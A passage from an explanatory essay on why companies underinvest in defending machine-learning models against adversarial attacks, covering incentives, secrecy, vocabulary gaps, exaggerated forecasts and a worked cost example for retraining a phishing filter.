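Incentives probably explain some of what researchers choose to study. Boenisch's team notes that academics typically try to beat a benchmark on fixed data, while people in industry have a performance target and can change the data or the model to reach it. A new attack on a familiar image dataset is easy to compare with earlier work, whereas a year spent inside one company may produce results that nobody else can check. This explanation fits the counts of papers, but the surveys covered practitioners' work and did not ask researchers why they chose their topics.

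Secrecy makes it harder for researchers to learn from companies. Two multinational companies refused to take part in the study by Bieringer and colleagues after internal risk assessments, which is partly why it covers only start-ups. Companies have good reason not to tell strangers how their fraud detection works, but researchers who can't see a deployed system have to guess what it contains, and the easiest guess is a single model that answers every query. Secrecy also protects companies less than some of them assume. A 2021 study of phone apps, which Apruzzese's team cites, found that 41% of apps with machine learning didn't protect their models at all, so anyone who installed one of those apps could probably copy its model.

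Differences in vocabulary caused misunderstandings in the interviews. A common glossary would help, but it wouldn't give a data scientist the time or permission to build a defence. Robustness researchers don't always agree on terms either, and Apruzzese's team found inconsistencies even in well-regarded papers.

Companies may also have judged correctly that other risks come first. One security analyst told the Microsoft team that phishing and malware were the main threats and that attacks on models looked "futuristic". In 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that computing an adversarial example is much easier than building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving recognisable traces. Since many simpler attacks already got past detectors, he saw no reason to prioritise adversarial examples. Field evidence from the same period, including the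 phishing pages that Apruzzese's team examined, largely supports him.

Exaggerated warnings may have made practitioners more sceptical. In 2020, the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples. Neither the surveys nor the phishing data suggests a share close to that. A security manager who heard the prediction and then saw no such attacks had some reason to discount the next warning.

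Berlin's reasoning is sound for a company that studies the attacks it faces. That reasoning can't explain the behaviour of people who had never heard of evasion, because they couldn't have compared it with other risks. They may still have been right to spend their money elsewhere, but only by luck.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company with the phishing filter expects adversarial retraining to cost $40,000 a year and to halve its losses from emails written to fool the filter. If those losses are $10,000 a year, retraining saves $5,000. It saves more than it costs only if the losses exceed $80,000 a year. But the company can't tell whether retraining is worth the money unless it keeps records tracing stolen passwords back to the emails that got through. Those records may be a better first purchase than a new defence or another survey.

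Agents make it riskier for teams to work separately. If one team tests a mail assistant's model and another sets the assistant's permissions on the mail server, neither can estimate how much damage a single malicious email might do to the company unless they share what they know.
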